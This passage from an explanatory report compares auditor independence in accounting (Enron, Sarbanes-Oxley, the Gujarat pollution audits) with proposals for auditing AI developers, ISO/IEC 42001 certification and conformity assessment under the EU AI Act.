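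Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen took him off Enron matters after the client complained.

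Andersen's auditors knew about many of the partnerships and accepted Enron's accounting for them, so a larger sample of invoices would not have solved this problem.

Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

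At the time, American accountants largely regulated themselves. The big firms reviewed each other's work every three years, under a board that the profession funded. Deloitte had just reviewed Andersen, and its favourable report came out within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Most of its money comes from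 a compulsory fee on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its fee, which managers had often done before.

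The company still pays its auditor, and the same firm can audit it for decades. Partner rotation limits how close one person gets to a client, but the firm would still lose as much if the client left.

Audits can go badly wrong even under these rules. According to the PCAOB's staff report on its 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits it examined had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence for it, down from 46% in 2023. The four largest American firms did better, at 20% in 2024 and 26% the year before. These figures don't show how many accounts were wrong, because an auditor with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. They also don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose the riskier ones. But the auditors claimed reasonable assurance in every opinion, and investors couldn't tell which ones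 lacked enough evidence.

Current and former staff of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, helped partners at KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the board was planning to inspect, and the SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

### The Gujarat experiment

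Because Sarbanes-Oxley left the client paying, its record can't show what would happen if someone else paid. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, factories there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the experiment changed four things:

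- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose its own.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, which the study calls back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

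Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more to blame for the false reports than the individual auditors were.

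More honest audits also led the plants to cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted the most.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks, because the plants got all of them together. Back-checks need something a second team can measure again. A second auditor could rerun an AI safety test, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors who can replace each other. Gujarat had one, but few organisations can yet assess a leading AI developer.

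### Who could oversee AI auditors?

Outside assessors usually work for AI developers under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. In *Going pro?*, a study of AI assurance as a profession, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) treat any assessor under contract to the assessed company as a second party. Andersen was also a second party by that definition, which is stricter than ISO/IEC's.

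Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor. People would have to observe a waiting period before moving between developers and auditors. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not choose one.

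An overseer for AI auditors created now might make immature methods compulsory. The PCAOB took over a profession that already had written standards and thousands of trained people, and AI auditing has little of either. Some practitioners told Groves and colleagues that standards already tend to limit what assurance covers and achieves. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", but they argue that a non-profit could revise its rules as fast as the private sector changes. They also propose independent research on audit quality and a tiered accreditation programme. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, which the new body would presumably regulate.

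Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed a looser arrangement in a 2025 bill, SB 813. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, each of which could set its own safety requirements and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. The non-profit Fathom, which supported the idea, calls such bodies independent verification organisations and wants them to compete.

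Critics of this model fear that developers seeking legal protection would choose the least demanding verifier. Supporters reply that the state could withdraw its approval from a lax verifier, and that competing private bodies can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. The Gujarat results support the critics' concern, because auditors there also competed for clients and most violations went unreported. SB 813 did not pass in 2025, but the idea soon reached Congress. Fathom welcomed the main federal bill of 2026 as the most complete national framework yet for independent verification.

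Government testers avoid the payment problem because the developer neither chooses nor pays them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI*. CAISI cannot license auditors or block a release. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI and overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

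Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments, which may lack the needed expertise, staff and speed. A stronger CAISI might solve these problems, but it would still answer to whichever administration was in power. Alternatively, CAISI could repeat only a random sample of private auditors' tests. That would need fewer staff than auditing every developer, and would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat.

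Assessors could also regulate themselves through training, exams, codes of conduct and membership bodies, and the UK government has chosen to start with this approach. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or near AI assurance. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but did not agree on who should certify them. They also warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to improve it much.

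American accountants had exams and codes and reviewed each other's work before 2002, but this did not prevent Andersen's failures. The best reply is that a licensing body needs qualified people to license, and someone has to train them. Groves and colleagues recommend professional norms in addition to formal accountability. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review, because September's White House accord with AI companies doesn't define who may assess the companies. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules.

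### The dispute over licensing in Congress

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the federal government responsible for licensing. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license independent verification organisations and set minimum requirements for their work. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and the auditor would not need a licence.

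At least every six months, a licensed verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the plan was good enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check whether an earlier finding could be reproduced, much like a back-check.

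The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over such a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Perhaps few small organisations would take the work without this protection. Investors can sue a financial auditor on easier terms, though.

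Verifiers would also have to apply a vague standard. Under the bill, protection against catastrophe is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. Each verifier would propose its own tests and measures when applying for a licence, so a developer could pick the verifier whose methods suited it best, within limits set by the Under Secretary.

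Other critics see gaps in the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office that would do all the licensing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Sarbanes-Oxley protected whistleblowers, after an Enron vice-president had warned the company's chairman about its accounting months before the collapse. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. The bill would make developers and verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but an auditor also needs records from before the assessment began.

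In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside assessment, but they differ on who may do it:

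| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess the largest developers | Organisations with a government licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Whether the department can set standards for assessors | Yes, and it can update them | No |
| Who hires the assessor | The developer | The developer |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if the department asks it to |

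Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who predicts that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic called its proposals sensible, but its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

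The best argument against licensing is that officials could abuse it. An administration hostile to one developer could refuse licences to strict but fair auditors and grant them to its friends. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the government had targeted it. The risk of abuse justifies letting courts review licensing decisions, but it is a weak reason to have no standards. Even before 2002, accountants had to pass exams and let other firms review their work, and Anthropic's draft would not let the government require either of AI auditors.

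But licensing would not solve the payment problem. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audits. That rule would not have helped with Enron. Andersen's fee didn't depend on a favourable opinion, but the firm stood to lose future fees if it upset the client. The FRONTIER Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary, who might be able to require rotation. It also asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

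Neither proposal was close to becoming law by late November 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but not yet the full text. Anthropic's proposal was still a discussion draft when it leaked. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

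## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

Any company can already pay for a certificate about how it manages AI, while Congress is still considering who may audit the largest AI developers. The certifier checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) wrote for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A bank that only buys AI software can therefore hold the same kind of certificate as the company that built it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, and an AI product cannot be certified against it.

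### What the standard requires

Suppose a British company sells software that ranks job applications. (The company is invented, and so are its products.) To meet the standard, it has to:

1. Decide which products, offices and activities its AI management system covers.
2. Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, such as who can stop a release.
3. Assess the risks, for example that the software ranks older applicants lower.
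4. Assess the software's impact on people and society, including applicants, who are not the company's customers and may not know that it exists.
5. Choose controls, meaning measures to reduce those risks.
6. Monitor the results, audit itself and have senior managers review how the system is working.
7. Correct whatever falls short of the requirements, and deal with the cause.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as training data, suppliers and information for users. The company compares its own measures with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out the others.

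For most of these steps, the company must make a decision and record it, but the standard leaves the decision to the company. ISO/IEC write that the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". The company could decide that its software may wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and the standard gives no error rate for an auditor to compare that with.

### From application to renewal

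Certifiers follow two other standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems in general and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of their clauses.

The company first proposes a scope, and the certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company can't, for example, certify its software while leaving out the team that trains it. The company must also declare any information it won't show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit can't go ahead.

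In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents. They look at the policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, judge whether the company is ready, and plan what evidence to ask for next.

In stage 2, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. If the company requires a fairness test before each release, they might pick several releases, ask for the test records and interview the person who approved them. A financial auditor tests a control over invoices in much the same way.

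The auditors then report their findings. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system works, as when a company has never assessed its software's impact on applicants. The company has to correct it before it can get a certificate. A minor nonconformity might be a single missing test record, and a credible plan to correct it is usually enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to certify the company.

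The certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit within 12 months of its decision to certify, another in the second year, and a renewal audit before the certificate expires. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate before then.

Anyone can normally ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the audit findings are confidential unless the company agrees to release them. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a company passed easily or had to fix much of its management system first.

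### A certificate for one product line

Suppose the company also sells a chatbot that answers employees' questions about pay and holidays. It built the chatbot in a hurry and would rather not show it to an auditor. The standard allows this, because ISO/IEC define an organisation so that it can be part of a larger one. The company's certificate therefore covers "development, testing and support of the application-ranking product at the Leeds office". A customer who wants to buy both products could conclude the following:

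| What the buyer wants to know | What the certificate supports |
|---|---|
| Does the company assess the ranking software's risks? | Yes, an outside auditor found that it does |
| Does the software rank applicants accurately and fairly? | Only that the company has its own criteria and checks against them |
| Is the language model inside it, which another company supplies, any good? | Only that the company has considered the risks of relying on a supplier |
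| Did anyone test last week's update? | Only that a procedure for updates was working at the last audit |
| Did the company take the same care over the chatbot? | Nothing |
| Will the buyer's own recruiters use the software properly? | Nothing |

A certified company must promptly tell its certifier about major changes to its management system, but a routine software update doesn't count as one. A company that releases an update every week could therefore make about 50 between audits without having to report them. The certificate also doesn't prove that the company obeys the law, because under ISO/IEC 17021-1 this kind of audit is not a legal compliance audit. The quality system that the EU AI Act requires has a separate standard, EN 18286.

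Real certificates have limits of the same kind. In November 2024 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate covering four named services, including its text-recognition and speech-transcription software. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed that audit a year later with no findings. This means the auditors reported no failure to meet the standard, but it doesn't show how often the transcription software gets a word wrong.

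Certified companies and their certifiers sometimes make broader claims about what the certificate shows. KPMG (2026), whose Canadian firm holds one, writes that certification can help users trust the management system "and the related outputs". BSI (2025), a large British certifier, says certification demonstrates that a company develops and manages its AI systems "responsibly, transparently, and ethically". ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* more accurately says that the standard "does not certify products or services". The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and the company may not put the certifier's mark on them.

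### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, sets the rules for certifiers of AI management systems. Each auditor must have worked in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and some experience of auditing other management systems. The lead auditor should normally have worked on at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until 2027 three information-security audits are accepted instead, because few people have the AI experience yet.

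The audit team as a whole has to understand the kind of AI it is auditing. Even so, someone with a year's experience of AI can probably check whether a company ran its fairness test, but may struggle to judge whether the test was any good.

Certifiers work under stricter independence rules than Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron and also sold it consulting. They may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, carry out those clients' internal audits, or recommend specific solutions. They also may not outsource the audit to another firm. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, as factories chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system of pollution audits.

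Accreditation is the main safeguard against a lenient certifier. UKAS, the British accreditation body, watched certifiers carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India before it accredited any of them for this standard. This check is weaker than Gujarat's back-checks, because a certifier knows when UKAS is watching and nobody repeats the audit afterwards. A certifier can also issue certificates without accreditation. A-LIGN (2024), an American firm, issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in September 2024 and announced its accreditation in October.

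The American accreditation body, ANAB, opened its programme in January 2024 and accredited its first certifier, Schellman, that September (Schellman, 2024). In December, BSI announced an accreditation from the Dutch body, RvA (BSI, 2024). ISO/IEC 42006 had not yet been published, so accreditors approved these first certifiers without an international standard for what an AI auditor should know. ANAB has since added ISO/IEC 42006 to its requirements (ANAB, *ISO/IEC 42001*).

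UKAS ran a pilot first, and BSI announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first certifier to complete it. ISOQAR had gained UKAS accreditation by March 2026 (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026), and LRQA has also gained it. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers by September 2026. Adding up such lists would count some firms more than once, since BSI, for example, has three accreditations, including one it gained from ANAB in March.

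There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The consultancy BCG (2026) said in January that it had been among the first 100 organisations to get one. A total of around that size would be tiny compared with the totals for older standards. Global STD (2025), summarising a survey by ISO, gives about 1.47 million certificates in 2024 for ISO 9001 (quality management) and about 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). Its list does not include ISO/IEC 42001.

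### Britain's three routes to quality

Most AI assurance is not certification against ISO/IEC 42001. A firm might test a bank's lending software for bias, for example, or review a hospital's plans for using AI. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to show customers that such services are any good:

| Route | Who or what gets approval | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
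| Professional certification or registration | The individual assessor | Few suitable courses and qualifications exist |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and expensive, and methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Firms' services vary too much for one set of requirements |

The government cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. But it thought that certifying assurance methods now might imply that experts agree when they don't, and make the methods harder to improve. It also pointed to Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms.

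Accreditation had a similar problem, because there were too few standards to accredit firms against. The government thought accredited management-system certification might be the most practical near-term option, and noted that UKAS was still testing it for AI.

It therefore started with people. A trained assessor can change methods as the field improves, which a certified method can't do by itself. The weakness is that even a well-qualified assessor needs a sound method. The government took as its model the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people who protect computer systems, and suggested certifying AI auditing first because it is a relatively mature specialism.

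The consortium meant to build the profession did not launch until June 2026. The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. UKAS turned its pilot into a working scheme within three months of the roadmap. The scheme covers only certifiers of AI management systems, not bias testers or other assurance firms.

### Do management-system certificates change outcomes?

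ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether it makes AI systems better. The closest good evidence comes from workplace safety, where the OHSAS 18001 standard also required employers to adopt procedures but set no maximum number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data for individual workplaces.

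They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek certification, and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. Comparing changes removes the effect of any difference between the groups that stayed constant over time. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cut those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

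BSI, which sells such certificates, overstated the evidence when it wrote that this research could "conclusively prove" the benefit. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, and matching can't rule out that a new manager who cared about safety brought in the certificate along with other improvements. Among six companies in Iran, injuries were not clearly lower in years when the companies were certified, though a sample that small could easily miss a 20% fall.

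Viswanathan and colleagues also found that workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. This makes the certificate more useful to a buyer, because certified suppliers tend to be safer whether or not certification made them so. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory should count only the 20%, because compulsion would not turn every employer into the kind that volunteers. The same will probably be true of ISO/IEC 42001 if large customers start to demand it from all their suppliers.

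The effect may also be smaller for AI. A factory that investigates an injury usually knows how to put a guard on the machine, but an AI company can follow every procedure, discover that its model sometimes produces made-up facts, and still not know how to stop it. The effect would be hard to measure, because AI companies have no common method for counting harmful errors like the one American employers use for injuries.

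### A certified company with a bad model

A company with a mediocre product can still be certified, because auditors judge its results against its own objectives. Suppose the company with the ranking software aims to put 80% of good applicants on the shortlist and manages 81%, while a competitor aims for 95% and reaches 93%. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors must determine whether a company has achieved its objectives, so the competitor would have to explain its shortfall even though its software is better. A certificate would not show the percentage either company achieved.

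A certificate also doesn't mean that nothing will go wrong. Anthropic received one in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. In August 2026, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its own risk rating. This is consistent with the certificate, since a company with a working management system is supposed to notice such incidents and revise its assessment. But a customer would have been wrong to take the certificate as a statement about how the models behave.

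The best argument for these certificates is that other checks depend on the practices they require. Suppose an outside tester finds that the ranking software marks down applicants over 50. To fix this, the company has to know which version the tester used, what data it was trained on, which customers are running it and who has the authority to withdraw it. Without those records, the company might repair the wrong version, or argue for months about who should make the repair. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly in this way, because nobody made sure that the work on open hazards got done.

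This defence works only if the certificate comes with test results. A buyer of the ranking software should ask for the scope statement and the statement of applicability, and then for error rates on applicants like its own. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a body that certifies AI products to accept an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of auditing the company's processes again. The body would still need separate requirements for the product, including how many good applicants the software may reject.

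## The EU AI Act: legal conformity assessment and the breast-implant precedent

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets legal requirements for AI products and for the companies that sell them. The EU checks these products much as it checks toys, lifts and medical implants. Many companies assess their own products, and where the law requires an outside check, the company usually chooses and pays the checker. This approach failed badly with PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a large German certifier approved its quality system.

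### How EU product law works

According to the European Commission, EU product laws have since 1985 set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. For example, the law on toys requires that parts of toys for children under three be too large to swallow or inhale. A European standard supplies the test, in which no part may fit entirely inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres across.

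Private standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A manufacturer can comply with the law in another way, but then has to show that its solution meets those requirements.

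Before selling a product, the manufacturer puts together a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies with EU law, but many buyers wrongly take it as proof that an official has examined the product. For riskier products, the manufacturer first needs approval from a notified body, usually a private testing or certification company designated by a member state.

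Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can ask for the technical file, test samples and order a recall. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2008), a template for EU product laws, allows importers to sell only compliant products and requires a manufacturer's representative to keep the declaration and the technical file ready for inspectors.

### Which AI systems need an outside check

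The AI Act applies most of its product requirements to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need third-party assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for uses that the Act itself lists. Examples in the European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan.

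Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the requirements for these systems. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 17 adds a quality-management system for the provider, the Act's name for the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Who checks all this before the system goes on sale depends on the type of system:

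| Type of system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Listed biometric uses, such as face recognition in a crowd, if the provider fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| The same biometric uses, if such standards don't exist or the provider follows only part of them | A notified body |
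| AI in a product that already needs a notified body | That product's notified body, in the same assessment |

If the police or immigration authorities are going to use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.

#### Self-assessment: ranking job applicants

Suppose the fictional British company that sells software for ranking job applications wants customers in the EU. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never systems that profile people, and this software does. The company therefore appoints a representative in the EU, assesses the risks to applicants, examines its training data for bias and writes the technical file.

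It then carries out what the Act calls internal control. It checks its own quality-management system against Article 17 and its technical file against Articles 9 to 15, and confirms that it built the software as the file describes. If satisfied, it signs the declaration, adds the CE mark, enters the software in an EU database and starts selling. It must keep the file for ten years, monitor how the software performs in use and report serious incidents.

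No outsider has to examine the software before an employer uses it to reject people. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate either, since Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But the company must state its accuracy figures in the instructions, which gives customers information they wouldn't get from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A large company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it has a reason to be honest. How well the threat of a fine works depends on whether the authorities have the staff to inspect the files.

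#### A notified body: recognising faces at an airport

Suppose another company sells software to an airport for picking out faces in a crowd, and other laws allow the airport to use it. Until the Commission has cited standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, the company needs a notified body. The company may apply to only one at a time, which makes it harder to play several off against each other.

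The notified body begins with the quality-management system, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would, and then examines the face-recognition system. It has access to the training and test data and can ask for more evidence. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests of its own. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only when all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the training data breaks the rules, the company must retrain the system before it applies again.

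A successful company gets a certificate for up to four years and needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect compliance. This approval rule is much stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, under which companies can make routine updates without reporting them. The notified body's four-digit number appears next to the CE mark, so a buyer can see whether anyone other than the provider was involved.

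### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, made breast implants near Toulon and sold them around the world. It filled most of them with a gel that it mixed from industrial silicone, although its technical file specified a much more expensive medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier.

PIP's notified body from 1997 was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV examined the design file and audited the quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, announcing each visit in advance. It didn't inspect PIP's business records or test any implants. Before each visit, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and made sure the paperwork mentioned only the approved gel.

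Comparing the factory's gel purchases with its implant production might have exposed the fraud. To use invented figures, a factory that makes 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 8 tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medical-device regulator visited the factory, found the industrial silicone and took the implants off the market. By then at least 300,000 women had them. In December 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

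#### What the courts decided about TÜV Rheinland

PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV, which replied that PIP had deceived it too. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of when patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June because it saw no sign that TÜV had received such evidence.

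The French courts took longer and came to the opposite conclusion about the same audits. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In 2021 appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both found that TÜV had been negligent.

#### Surprise visits and product samples

The EU's medical-device regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, requires most of the checks that TÜV hadn't made. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year, and at least once every five years they must visit without warning and test samples of the product. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a factory buys matches the number of devices it produces.

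The 2017 regulation also tightened the vetting of notified bodies. The need was clear by 2012, when undercover reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph found a notified body in Slovakia willing to approve an invented hip implant modelled on one that had been recalled for safety reasons.

The audits of PIP were weak because they compared documents only with other documents. If PIP had followed its quality system, the implants would have been safe, but TÜV had no evidence from the implants to show whether it did. The same deception would be easier with AI. A provider could have a large, careful model assessed and then serve customers a smaller one that costs less to run. The provider might not intend to cheat if an engineer made the switch to save money and nobody thought of the certificate.

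Assessors could catch this more easily than TÜV could have caught PIP. They could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with the one in use, or open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the tests without telling the provider. The AI Act allows notified bodies to run extra tests during their periodic audits, but it doesn't require surprise checks. Most providers of listed systems won't have a notified body, so any surprise check of them will have to come from a market surveillance authority.

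### Late standards, and the first one to arrive

In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards. It reviewed all the drafts from their joint committee, JTC 21, in February 2025 and found problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. JTC 21 then missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, however, dates the standard's formal adoption to 12 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through a decision that took effect on 14 October. The standards for the other requirements are still in development.

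A provider that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which requires a quality-management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". The provider gets no presumption that its data is suitable, that people can oversee the system properly or that the results are accurate enough, because those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15.

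In its request for the standards, the European Commission described the Act's presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 and left Article 17 out of that description. It has nevertheless treated Article 17 as a requirement that a harmonised standard can cover. A provider in a dispute with a regulator may therefore want more to rely on than a citation of the standard.

#### How EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001

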